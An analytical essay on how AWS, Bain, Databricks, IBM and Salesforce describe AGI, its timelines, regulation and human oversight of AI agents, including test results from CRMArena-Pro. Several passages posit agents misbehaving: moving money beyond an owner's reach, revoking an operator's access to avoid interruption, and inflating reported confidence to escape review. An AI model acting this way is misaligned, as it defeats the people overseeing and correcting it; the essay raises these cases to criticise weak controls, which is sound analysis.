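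AWS names no risks. Its section on challenges lists three obstacles to building AGI. AWS says that models can't make connections between domains, that they lack the emotional intelligence it thinks creativity requires, and that they lack sensory perception, including taste and smell. Neither taste nor smell counts towards Hendrycks and colleagues' score. AWS's evidence on connections between domains is out of date. AWS says that a language model needs extra training on medical data before it can work consistently as a medical chatbot, and that generative AI can't be "repurposed for other domains", but people now use the same chatbot for medical questions, contracts and code.

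Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers severe risks from the company's own most capable models in the areas of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. But AWS doesn't mention the framework in its explainer, and the framework governs what Amazon may release, not how customers should supervise agents they build on Amazon's cloud.

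### Bain's dates and Databricks' two answers

Bain attributes its dates to "research" that it doesn't identify. Its range of 2040 to 2061 matches a compilation of expert surveys by Cem Dilmegani, an analyst at the research firm AIMultiple. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reported the result in nearly the same words as Bain, as a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence between those years.

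That wording probably misstates the survey results. Each survey asks researchers how likely AGI (or something like it) is by various dates, and the headline result is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The current version of Dilmegani's compilation, *AGI/Singularity*, lists a 2023 survey that gave 2047, a survey of researchers who published at 2021 conferences that gave 2059, and a 2017 survey that gave 2060. The range therefore shows how much those years differ between surveys, not how likely AGI is to arrive within the range.

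Suppose a researcher puts the chance of AGI at 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2061. The year by which this researcher thinks AGI is 50% likely falls inside Bain's range, but the chance of AGI arriving between those dates is only 60% − 30% = 30%, not the 50% Bain's sentence implies. Bain's sentence also doesn't explain the other 50%. For this researcher, most of the remaining 70% is either an earlier arrival, which calls for faster preparation, or a later one, which calls for less.

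The surveys also asked about different events. One from 2018 asked when AI could do 99% of the tasks that people get paid for, and the answer, 2068, falls outside the range. Bain changed the event again, to "full AGI use", although a technology can exist for years before companies use it widely. Bain also claims that AGI will be in daily operations by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with its own definition, because an AI that can learn *any* intellectual task has no obvious partial version.

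By 9 November 2026, Dilmegani had narrowed the survey range to 2047–2061. The compilation's overall estimate, which also draws on prediction markets and individual forecasts, was the late 2020s to early 2030s. A company that relied on this estimate would have to start working out now how to switch off an AGI, whereas Bain's range would let it wait until the next decade.

Databricks gives no date for AGI. Its explainer answers "Does AGI Already Exist?" with "No", and gives the same answer to whether ChatGPT is AGI. But on 16 June 2026, Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told the company's annual conference, "We believe that AGI is already here". SiliconANGLE's *The AGI moment?* (2026) reports that he thought AI was "plenty smart" and that the remaining task was to get it into organisations.

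The explainer and Ghodsi disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Under the explainer's definition, AGI must have genuine understanding and form its own goals, while Ghodsi seems to have meant that models are capable enough to do office work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the same conference that AGI was almost "a feeling, not a defined thing". Databricks still gave customers two opposite answers, each accompanied by a sales pitch. The explainer recommends Databricks to companies that want to stay "grounded in real-world capabilities" instead of speculating about the long term, and Ghodsi was launching tools for AI agents when he spoke.

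Those tools address control more than the explainer does. According to SiliconANGLE, Ghodsi counts control, context and cost among the things holding AGI back. SiliconANGLE also describes Unity AI Gateway, a Databricks product that provides security controls, cost management and monitoring of agents. These are useful, ordinary engineering controls.

### What an explainer page is for

A page like this is meant to appear when someone searches for a term and to move that person towards buying something. None of the four companies describes its method, but GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, has published its own in the *SEO Content Manual*. SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the practice of making pages rank high in search results. One of the manual's listed goals is to "convince readers to take specific actions and to convert", which means to become customers.

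According to the manual, a writer should choose a search term, study the pages on the first page of results, cover the same subtopics, and fill any gaps. The writer then turns to the questions that Google shows under "People also ask". The finished page should contain links that lead to the next stage of a purchase and calls to action such as "contact us".

If the four companies work in a similar way, that would explain why Databricks answers "Is ChatGPT AGI?" and keeps writing out "artificial general intelligence (AGI)" long after defining it. It might also explain why AWS and Bain describe the same five research approaches in the same order: symbolic, connectionist, universalist, whole-organism and hybrid. Four of these go back to Goertzel's survey article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), which called the connectionist group "emergentist", a name AWS still gives in brackets. Bain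 could have taken the list from AWS, or both could have taken it from a third page. Either way, the repetition isn't independent evidence that AGI research still divides up like this.

Bain's missing citation is also consistent with marketing practice. GitLab advises writers to put outside links low on the page and to avoid linking to anything on the same topic, because the reader might leave and become someone else's customer. This is sensible marketing, but leaving out sources makes a forecast hard to check.

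The commercial purpose is plainest where a company attaches each part of AGI to something on sale. AWS names five technologies that drive AGI research and gives each one an Amazon product:

- deep learning: SageMaker
- generative AI: Bedrock
- language processing: Lex
- computer vision: Rekognition
- robotics: RoboMaker

Bain sells advice, so it connects the approaches to AGI research with its clients' industries. For example, it pairs symbolic AI with contract analysis and fraud detection, and whole-organism AGI with defence, construction and healthcare. Bain then lists three questions that it says leaders must answer before adopting AGI. For one of them, "Who should you partner with?", it suggests consultants.

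AWS's explainer describes AGI as theoretical but ends with "Get started with AGI by signing up for an AWS account today". The line probably comes from a template. AWS's *Cloud Computing Concepts Hub* holds 293 articles of this type, on subjects from SQL databases to chatbots, and an invitation to get started makes sense for nearly all of them. An explainer from the software company C3 AI has a similar section, headed "How C3 AI enables organizations to use artificial general intelligence", but corrects the heading in the section's first sentence, which says that C3 AI "does not provide artificial general intelligence".

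AWS doesn't seem to keep its AGI page up to date. The page recommends RoboMaker, a service for simulating robots in the cloud, to engineering teams "when researching AGI", but AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* records that the company closed it on 10 September 2025. AWS hadn't removed the discontinued service from the page, so it probably hadn't reconsidered the lack of a section on risk either. The page is therefore poor evidence of what AWS thought about AGI in 2026, though customers could still read it.

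Fewer of them may be arriving through search, because Google now often answers questions with an AI summary. These summaries appear on 57.9% of searches phrased as questions, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Using data from December 2025, Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* found that the top-ranking page had a 58% lower average clickthrough rate when a summary was present. This is a correlation, and Ahrefs sells search tools, but a drop in clicks is plausible. A summary can easily replace a site's definition of AGI, whereas *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) argues that a site keeps its visitors when only that site can meet their need, such as by completing a transaction.

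The companies' wording may still reach people through those summaries. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) found that about 78% of 149,912 citations in AI search answers went to corporate pages. It used prompts related to brands, so the share for "What is AGI?" could be quite different. But if AI search draws on these explainers, readers could get AWS's definition without the sign-up line that shows why AWS published it.

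### Differences that selling doesn't explain

All four companies want customers, but their descriptions of AGI range from mentioning no risks to warning that nobody may be able to switch it off. One possible explanation is what each company sells. Bain has a reason to describe dangers because consultancies profit from clients' uncertainty, while a cloud provider that wants people to open accounts has a reason not to mention them.

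McKinsey doesn't fit this theory well. It sells much the same services as Bain to much the same clients, yet its 2024 explainer dropped the warnings about civilisation. Databricks doesn't fit well either. It sells monitoring for AI agents and could easily have directed readers to that product after the paragraph on control problems, but its explainer ends with a general link to its "AI solutions". Interlake Mecalux's article describes warehouse robots, route planning and inventory management at some length but names none of the company's own products.

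The differences may have more ordinary causes. A later writer following GitLab's instruction to fill gaps left by competitors might add a section on existential risk, and Databricks' explainer is long enough to include one on films. Individual writers also matter, but Databricks credits its article to "Databricks Staff" and the other three name no author, so an outsider can't tell whether Bain's warning reflects the firm's considered view or one writer's.

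## IBM: doubts about AGI and a policy of regulating uses

IBM sells software, consulting and mainframe computers to large organisations, and has lobbied on AI law since 2020. It has published two web pages about AGI, and its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has given a numerical estimate of the chance of reaching AGI with current technology. These statements make it possible to check whether IBM's advice to governments follows from its view of AGI.

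### Eight definitions and one mention of alignment

IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, by Bergmann and Downie (first published in 2024, last updated on 14 July 2026), defines AGI as a hypothetical stage at which AI "can match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". Bergmann and Downie say experts don't agree on what would qualify. To show why, they go through eight families of definition from the paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

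| What would count as AGI | IBM's comment |
|---|---|
| Passing the Turing test | People are easy to fool, as a simple 1966 chatbot called ELIZA showed |
| Consciousness ("strong AI") | Nobody agrees on what understanding is, or whether a program can have it |
| Working like a human brain | Many of the best models don't closely resemble one |
| Human-level performance on cognitive tasks | Which tasks, and which people? |
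| Ability to learn new tasks | Current models fall short; a chatbot can't also learn to drive |
| Doing economically valuable work | This leaves out abilities with no clear price, and may count only systems in actual use |
| Flexible and general capabilities | The five test tasks that the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed may not cover all of intelligence |
| "Artificial capable intelligence", such as turning $100,000 into $1 million | Too narrow, and aiming only at profit is risky |

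Morris and colleagues also considered a ninth view, that the leading large language models (LLMs) already are AGI. Bergmann and Downie discuss it separately and answer that "current LLMs are not considered AGI", because these models lack people's adaptability, understanding of the real world and general problem-solving ability. IBM gives this firm answer without choosing a definition of AGI, though the answer is easier to defend under some of the eight definitions than others.

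The 2026 update is also weak evidence that IBM had reconsidered the question that year. The explainer still uses GPT-4, a model from 2023, to show what language models can't do. It also gives the wrong year for the *Jeopardy!* victory of IBM's own Watson system, 2013 instead of 2011.

The explainer has no section on risk. Its one mention of alignment, apart from the title of a paper in a footnote, is in its discussion of the $1 million test, which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in 2023. Bergmann and Downie criticise the test as a definition of AGI because "focusing solely on profit introduces significant alignment risks", but they don't explain those risks. One is that a system told only to make $1 million might mislead customers or borrow recklessly. Another is loss of control. The system's owner could freeze the account, so a system that ranks plans by their chance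 of reaching $1 million would have a reason to move the money somewhere the owner couldn't reach.

IBM's other page is closer to McKinsey's writing. In *Getting ready for artificial general intelligence with examples*, Mucci and Stryker list seven skills that AGI would need to master, the same as the eight in McKinsey's 2024 explainer but without language understanding. They call AGI "science fiction for now" and spend most of the page imagining what it could do for customer service, factories and hospitals. They mention control once, in a passage on investment, where they write that "human oversight would remain crucial for final decision-making". They do at least say who would decide. In their example, a fund manager adjusts the portfolio after the AGI spots a downturn.

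Krishna has described a more specific engineering control for the AI that companies use now. In a mid-2026 interview, Masters of Scale's *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, he recommended telling a model not to overstate its confidence, having a second model check for the first one's mistakes, and passing doubtful cases to a person. This improves on the Mecalux article's advice about exceptions because it doesn't rely on the first model alone to identify them. It works less well if both models miss the same mistakes, and it isn't designed for a model that deliberately hides its uncertainty.

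### What $8 trillion of data centres would have to earn

Krishna gave his view of AGI in an interview with Nilay Patel for The Verge's podcast Decoder, published in December 2025 as *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans in the AI era*. Patel suggested that the whole AI market was a bet on someone reaching AGI, and Krishna replied with a calculation about data centres. The industry measures the size of data centres by the electrical power they draw.

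He put the cost of filling a one-gigawatt data centre at about $80 billion. Companies chasing AGI had announced roughly 100 gigawatts in total, which would cost about $8 trillion. He said this "means you need roughly $800 billion of profit just to pay for the interest", and he saw "no way" to earn it.

Krishna didn't mention an interest rate, but $800 billion a year on $8 trillion is 10%. That would be a high interest rate for a company as rich as Microsoft. It is more reasonable as an average return to lenders and shareholders, because shareholders expect to earn more. At 5%, the companies would need $400 billion a year.

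The cost per gigawatt is also uncertain. In *IBM's CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*, Prickett Morgan (2025) thought $80 billion was a bit high, having heard $50 billion from others. At $50 billion, the total would fall to $5 trillion, and a 10% return on that would be $500 billion a year.

But Krishna also said companies would have to replace the equipment after five years. If that applied to the full $8 trillion, replacement would cost $1.6 trillion a year, twice the interest. The true figure would be lower, because buildings and power connections last longer than chips. Companies subtract this cost before they report a profit, so they would need far more than $800 billion in extra revenue. In mid-2026 Krishna was counting 125 gigawatts and $8 trillion to $12 trillion of spending, and he thought this implied close to $1 trillion in profit and, "in the best case", $4 trillion in additional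 revenue.

The weakest input to Krishna's calculation is probably the 100 gigawatts of announced capacity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *IBM CEO warns there's 'no way' hyperscalers like Google and Amazon*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the world's data centres were using about 55 gigawatts, 14% of it for AI. That is under 8 gigawatts for AI, so the announcements amounted to about 13 times what it was using. Investment in AI infrastructure by the big technology companies was on course to reach $380 billion in 2025, and at that rate spending $8 trillion would take 21 years. Krishna later called the announcements "verbal promises". His calculation is therefore a good argument that companies can't profitably carry out everything they have announced, but a weaker one about the smaller amount they may actually build.

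This arithmetic has no bearing on whether AGI is possible. Three companies could build AGI and compete so hard on price that none recovered its investment. Krishna expects general models to become commodities that customers can easily switch between, which would make that outcome more likely. Investors could also do well without AGI if ordinary office automation proved valuable enough. Krishna expects current AI to unlock "trillions of dollars of productivity" for businesses, although the companies selling it may not capture much of that value.

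Commercial interests may influence the calculations on both sides. TechSpot's *AMD and IBM's CEO doesn't see an AI bubble* points out that IBM has little to gain from a boom in AI chips. The chipmaker AMD would benefit greatly from one, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, says that fears of a bubble are overblown. Prickett Morgan wondered whether Krishna had "sour grapes" about Nvidia's dominance or was "the adult in the room".

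### Is the chance of AGI from current technology below 1%?

Later in the same interview, Krishna gave "really low odds", 0 to 1%, that "the current set of known technologies gets us to AGI". Language models are statistical, and he thought AGI would also require "fusing knowledge with LLMs", meaning the hard knowledge that people have spent thousands of years discovering. Even then, his answer on whether we would reach AGI was only "a maybe". He thought finding the missing idea was a job for universities, not companies, because so little is known about what it would be.

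It is hard to say what would prove Krishna wrong, because the answer depends largely on what counts as a new technology. For example, a hospital's language model might look up every prescription in a database of drug interactions, while a separate program blocks any that break a dosing rule. That system combines a statistical model with hard knowledge, and all its parts existed in 2025. If a much more capable version turned out to be AGI, Krishna could call the combination the breakthrough, while a critic could call it current technology with better engineering.

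The best evidence for Krishna's view is a survey for the 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. So Krishna's doubts were mainstream among researchers, whether or not they served IBM's interests.

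But 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability, and someone who put the chance at 20% could fairly call it unlikely. As an invented example, if the 76% gave it a 5% chance on average and everyone else gave it 50%, the average across the whole group would be 0.76 × 5% + 0.24 × 50%, or about 16%. The survey is therefore compatible with odds many times higher than Krishna's. The question was also about scaling, which is narrower than "known technologies", and the respondents answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

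That progress is the main evidence against the 1% estimate. AI is now good at writing and debugging code, which Brooks thought in 2018 was far out of reach. Krishna added to the evidence in mid-2026, when he said that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found nothing in IBM's tests that other models couldn't find, but that it let someone with "average skills" do work that used to take an expert in finding security flaws. IBM responded with Project Lightwell, a $5 billion programme to repair open-source software, which he said would have been impossible without current AI tools. Being good at code doesn't make AI good at everything, but a 1% estimate requires near certainty that language models will hit a barrier, and each ability they gain makes that harder to be sure of.

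Forecasts from late 2026 disagree about when AGI will arrive. In Dilmegani's compilation, expert surveys put it around the middle of the century, while the overall estimate is around 2030. The long timelines fit Krishna's view well, because two decades is plenty of time for university researchers to find a missing idea. Arrival by 2030 is hard to reconcile with his view, because someone would have to discover the idea, develop it and build it into a working system within about four years. Anyone who expects AGI that soon probably thinks current methods are nearly enough. Jensen Huang of Nvidia goes further and says AGI is already here, though he may be using an easier definition.

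IBM's explainer cites only long timelines for AGI. Its most recent forecast is the 2047 figure, from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Bergmann and Downie warn that experts can be poor forecasters in their own field, and quote Wilbur Wright, who recalled predicting in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for 50 years. He and his brother flew two years after that prediction.

Krishna reasonably thinks that current AI may be missing something, but he hasn't given a good reason to be 99% sure of it. His figure of "0 to 1 percent" reads more like emphasis than a calculated estimate.

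His later public arguments have mostly been about cost. He compares using the largest models for every job to taking the children to school in an 18-wheel lorry, and says that smaller models cost about a hundredth as much to run. His November 2026 commentary in Fortune, *IBM CEO: rationing AI is a slow way to lose*, was about the cost of running AI, which now exceeds the cost of training it. EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026) reports that later that month he forecast that within three to five years, models with downloadable weights would process 80% of the world's tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

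### From "precision regulation" to the AI Action Plan

IBM's policy is much older than Krishna's estimate. The company opened a policy unit, the IBM Policy Lab, in November 2019 and formally announced it in January 2020, VentureBeat reported. The lab's founding paper, *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* by Hagemann and Leclerc, proposed that a company's duties should depend on how risky each use of AI is. The company would judge the risk from the intended use, how much the user relies on the system, and "the level of automation (and human involvement)". It would then appoint an official responsible for AI ethics, disclose and explain its use of AI, and test for bias.

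IBM argued for regulating uses of AI at a US Senate hearing in May 2023, where Sam Altman of OpenAI also testified. Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities", according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023). IBM's witness argued in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (Montgomery, 2023) that AI is "just a tool", like a wrench. She said that people can use a wrench to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, but the rules for those products aren't mainly about the wrench.

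In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which Montgomery signed, asked for support for open-source AI, a single federal law in place of state laws, and export controls on hardware but not on model weights.

The three documents contain little about the most capable models, and almost nothing about the worst outcomes.

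| | Licensing of models | Advanced models | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding paper, 2020 | Nothing | No special treatment | Nothing |
| Senate testimony, 2023 | Nothing | Regulating AI apart from its uses "would be a serious error" | Nothing specific; AI systems "are within our control today" |
| Action Plan submission, 2025 | Nothing | "Novel regulatory approaches may be warranted at some point" | Nothing, except a reference to a RAND report that found no added biological risk |

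IBM also wrote that "we should not create a licensing regime for AI" in *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (Inquirer Business), and an IBM official repeated the point in the Daily Tribune (2025).

Montgomery's remark about control was part of her case against a six-month pause in AI development, which an open letter had called for that March. The remark was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, and the wrench comparison depends on it. But an AI agent, unlike a wrench, might plan around the person using it, and it would have that ability whatever it was used for.

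The 2025 submission shows how a rule about uses can miss such an agent. It advised policymakers to concentrate on "consequential" decisions, meaning those that significantly affect whether a consumer gets something on a list of high-risk items. In her testimony, Montgomery had given credit, housing and employment as examples of sensitive areas. If an agent moving a company's records to a new database revoked the night operator's access so that nobody could interrupt it, that decision would not deny a consumer anything. It would therefore fall outside the definition, however capable the agent was. The 2020 paper's approach would handle this case better, because a system that works all night without human involvement would score as riskier.

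IBM also began asking for lighter rules. In 2023 Montgomery said that companies with higher-risk uses "should be required to conduct impact assessments". By 2025 IBM was recommending "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)". By then a new administration wanted to avoid burdensome rules, and IBM urged it in the submission to adopt a "permissive regulatory regime", so IBM may have chosen its wording partly to suit the administration.

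Many other companies wanted similar things. The government received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, according to Mondaq. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) lists overriding state laws, balanced export controls, research funding, better infrastructure and permissive copyright rules among the common themes in company responses. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, put open-source AI first, as IBM did. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) reports that IBM also shared concerns with OpenAI, including public AI infrastructure, the government's own use of AI and the treatment of open-source models in export rules. On these points, the two companies asked for similar things even though OpenAI exists to build AGI and Krishna thinks its methods almost certainly won't get there.

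### Doubts about AGI or a business in smaller models?

IBM's stated reasons for its policy don't depend on when AGI will arrive. Its main argument against licensing is that a licensing system would raise costs, hold back smaller companies and open-source developers, and risk "regulatory capture", in which the leading firms shape the rules to keep rivals out. It argues that open models are safer because more people can find and fix their faults. As an example, it cites research on "self-destructing" models, which are meant to resist being adapted for harmful purposes. Researchers could develop these only because they had access to a model's weights. IBM also argues that evidence of danger from open weights is too limited to justify restrictions.

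The worry about regulatory capture is serious, since a licence that costs millions of dollars would favour companies that can afford it. The evidence on danger is weaker. The RAND report, from early 2024, found that the models of the time gave would-be attackers no advantage over a web search, but it couldn't establish what later models would be able to do. The submission also doesn't consider that nobody can recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them.

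All these positions suit IBM's business. Krishna says IBM is "not a foundation model provider". It trains a family of small open models called Granite, but it makes its money by helping companies use AI from many sources. Such a business benefits from cheap, interchangeable models, which a licensing system could make scarcer. IBM also owns Red Hat, an open-source software company it bought for $34 billion.

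IBM may benefit from rules about uses, even though they fall largely on the companies that deploy AI, many of which are its customers, because it sells those customers a product to help them comply. Shortly after the Senate hearing, a post on IBM's community website listed the testimony's themes of transparency, explainability, bias and risk management, and said that its watsonx.governance software could address all of them.

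IBM's position on liability follows the same pattern. *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI* reports that Krishna argued in 2023 that the creators of AI should be accountable for harm. He acknowledged that this would expose IBM to legal risk, but thought the risk was limited, partly because IBM mostly builds models for other companies. A few weeks after the hearing, Montgomery told senators in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* that existing common law could settle most questions of liability. She wanted regulators, not private lawsuits, to enforce AI rules.

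The dates are the strongest evidence that doubts about AGI didn't produce the policy. IBM proposed precision regulation under its previous chief executive, Ginni Rometty, nearly three years before ChatGPT and almost six before Krishna gave his estimate. The business explanation fits the timing better, though it doesn't show that IBM is insincere. IBM has spent decades selling software to banks and hospitals, where regulators already supervise each use, and it might honestly have concluded that regulation works best this way.

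The case for IBM's policy still depends partly on whether its doubts about AGI are right. In 2025 IBM argued that the consequences of imprecise rules for foundation models were "too great to risk untested solutions", in effect advising the government to wait for more evidence. Waiting is easy to defend if the chance of AGI from current technology is below 1%, but if it is closer to 16%, the government might need to test its rules before the evidence is complete, and IBM's submission proposes no way to do that.

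Krishna has since accepted one exception to regulating only uses. US officials had begun to examine new models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* (May 2026), he said that this arrangement "serves everybody very well" if the government reaches its judgments "within a few days or a few weeks", but that a "bloated bureaucracy" would not. These reviews examine the model itself, before anyone knows all the uses it will have. Concern about cyberattacks is a more likely reason for his accepting these reviews than a new view of AGI, since within weeks he was describing how Mythos had made attacks easier for people with ordinary skills.

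## Salesforce's alternative goal, Enterprise General Intelligence

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, sales and complaints, argued in 2025 that businesses should aim for something other than AGI. Goldman (2025) reports in *Wanted* that Salesforce's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, called AGI "a moving target" because people keep adding to the tasks it must perform. He proposed Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) instead.

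Savarese's founding essay for Salesforce, *How Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) Will Form a New Business Imperative*, defines EGI as AI for business "that excels in both capability and consistency". Savarese gives no date for AGI. He writes that "at least from a business perspective" it won't appear suddenly and take over human abilities, but doesn't explain why. The risks Salesforce names in a follow-up article are lost revenue, broken processes and damaged customer relationships, which could ruin a company but don't involve a system that people can't stop.

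### Four kinds of athlete and three phases of training

Savarese defines capability as handling complex business situations, working across several software systems, reasoning through rules, and delivering value "aligned with business goals". He defines consistency as reliable and predictable results, a good fit with existing systems, and "rigorous adherence to governance frameworks". The two form a capability-consistency matrix, whose four quadrants he compares to athletes.

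| Quadrant | Capability | Consistency | Savarese's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Generalist | Low | Low | A weekend tennis player with basic skills |
| The Prodigy | High | Low | A gifted but unpredictable footballer |
| The Workhorse | Low | High | A team player who is perfect in one position, like some traditional software |
| The Champion | High | High | An Olympic champion; this is EGI |

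The matrix has no scale, so a buyer can't use it to judge how reliable a Prodigy must become to count as a Champion. Savarese writes that Champions handle complex situations "flawlessly" and are already starting to emerge, but this overstates how well any agent tested so far performs.

Savarese also describes three phases of training. In pre-training, a model learns general skills such as language and basic reasoning. In fine-tuning, it learns an industry or business function, such as financial regulation. In "ultra-fine tuning", it adapts to one organisation. He expects companies to use several specialised agents instead of one system that does everything, so EGI is less general than its name suggests.

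Salesforce has since built a model that fits the second phase. *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company started from Nvidia's Nemotron design and trained Koa on synthetic data simulating work in 14 industries. CRM stands for customer relationship management, Salesforce's main business. Salesforce says that in its own tests, Koa matched or beat several leading general models on such work, with three times fewer errors.

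### Jagged intelligence

Savarese's scheme is meant to fix "jagged intelligence", the tendency of AI to do hard tasks well but fail at easy ones. Goldman credits Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, with coining the phrase in 2024.

Savarese gives the example of a riddle in which a man has to take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river without leaving the fox alone with the chicken or the chicken alone with the corn. His boat can hold him and three other things, so he can take everything at once. A ChatGPT model from 2024 answered with seven crossings, which is correct for the famous version, where the boat has room for only one item. The model had apparently matched the riddle to that version and missed the changed detail. A business could run into the same problem with a returns policy that looks standard except for one clause.

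To measure such failures, Salesforce released a set of 225 easy reasoning questions called SIMPLE, VentureBeat reported. SIMPLE measures jaggedness, or uneven performance across tasks, which is only one part of what Savarese means by consistency. An agent can also give different answers when someone repeats the same task, and it can break the company's rules in the same way every time. Putting all three problems on one axis makes the matrix easy to remember but hard to apply, because an agent could be excellent in one respect and terrible in another.

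### Confidence thresholds and a human at the helm

Control enters Savarese's scheme twice. It is part of the definition, since following governance rules counts towards consistency, and it is part of a "readiness framework" for companies that want to adopt EGI. The framework covers infrastructure, staff skills and risk governance. Under risk governance, Savarese tells companies to:

- sort the uses of AI by how severe the consequences could be and what regulators require
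- set the level of confidence an agent needs before it may act alone
- monitor the agent's performance against those thresholds
- decide how unusual cases reach a person

He calls the result "human-at-the-helm" oversight, in which a person supervises more or less closely depending on "context, confidence, and consequence" rather than approving each decision, as a person in the loop does. This is an engineering control, much more specific than the advice from McKinsey or the four explainers. It also makes sense of Salesforce's claim elsewhere that EGI delivers results "without human intervention", since an agent could handle easy cases alone and pass the rest to a person.

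An invented example shows how oversight could depend on the consequences of a mistake. An online shop uses an agent to decide refund requests. A staff review costs $4 and always reaches the right decision, while a wrong decision costs $80. If *q* is the chance that the agent is right, letting it act alone costs (1 − *q*) × $80 on average. That is less than $4 when *q* is above 95%, so the shop lets the agent act alone only above that threshold. For decisions where a mistake costs $800, the threshold rises to 99.5%.

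The threshold works only if the agent's confidence is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 97% of the time when it reports 97% confidence. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests a day and the agent's confidence is above the threshold on 800 of them, averaging 97%.

| Invented figures for the 800 requests | Well calibrated | Badly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence the agent reports | 97% | 97% |
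| Decisions that are right | 97% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions per day | 24 | 160 |
| Cost of wrong decisions | $1,920 | $12,800 |
| Cost if staff reviewed all 800 instead | $3,200 | $3,200 |

The badly calibrated agent costs the shop four times as much as handling these requests without automation. Staff wouldn't notice from their own work, because they see only the 200 requests the agent was unsure about. A dashboard of confidence levels would look the same for both agents, so the shop has to check outcomes. If staff reviewed a random 50 of the 800 decisions, at a cost of $200, they would expect to find one or two mistakes from the first agent and ten from the second. Savarese's advice to monitor performance could cover this check, but he doesn't mention calibration or say where the confidence figure should come from.

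Bad calibration is a realistic worry. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier research that found agents overconfident. It also notes that calibration changes with the mix of cases, which could shift for the shop after a product recall. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that agents are harder to calibrate than chatbots because a mistake at any step can spoil the result, while the usual methods look only at the last action.

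Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a paper from the software company SAP, describes a small agent trained to predict at each step whether it would eventually succeed. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. But if a 12-point gap applied to those 800 requests at the shop, the agent would make 120 mistakes costing $9,600, still three times the cost of using staff.

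Thresholds have another weakness if the agent supplies its own confidence figure. An agent that ranks plans by their chance of finishing the job could have a reason to report 96% when its actual estimate is 90%, because a lower figure would bring in a person who might reject the plan. Random checks would help here too, if the agent can't predict which decisions staff will check.

### What Salesforce's tests found in 2025

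Salesforce's researchers built simulated companies to test AI agents. The first version, CRMArena, had nine customer service tasks for three roles: service agent, analyst and manager. Even with guided prompting, the AI agents succeeded at function-calling, or using software tools, less than 65% of the time.

Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) released the larger version, *CRMArena-Pro*, in May. They simulated two companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers, with about 84,000 invented records between them. They wrote 19 kinds of task, such as sending a complaint to the right queue, spotting an invalid combination of products on a quote, and drawing lessons from sales calls. They then gave 3,800 queries to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In the single-turn tests, the agent got all the information at once. In the multi-turn tests, a second AI played the user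 and revealed the details gradually, so the agent had to ask questions.

| Average success | Single-turn, business | Single-turn, consumer | Multi-turn, business | Multi-turn, consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1% | 58.3% | 35.1% | 30.0% |
| o1 | 47.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 29.2% | 19.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.2% | 24.9% | 16.3% | 15.1% |

Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures to see why conversation made the tasks so much harder. In nine, the agent hadn't collected all the information it needed, while the simulated user was at fault in only one.

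Consistency is half of Salesforce's definition of Enterprise General Intelligence, but these averages give limited information about it. A score of 58% could come from an agent that always handles the same 58% of cases correctly, or from one that has a 58% chance of success on every case. The first agent is much more useful because a company can learn which cases to give it.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents would protect confidential information, using 480 requests for other customers' personal details, internal figures and company secrets. With the standard instructions, which did not tell the agents to keep anything confidential, every model refused less than 3% of the requests. When the researchers added instructions to decline such requests, refusals in the single-turn tests rose to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% for GPT-4o mini, but only 2% for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini's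 success rate on ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. Several models also refused less often in longer conversations.

Even the model that best protected confidential information gave it out or otherwise failed to decline in more than a third of cases when told the rule. A company that needs to keep information confidential shouldn't rely on instructions to the model. It can instead block the customer-facing agent from opening other customers' records, which works however the model behaves.

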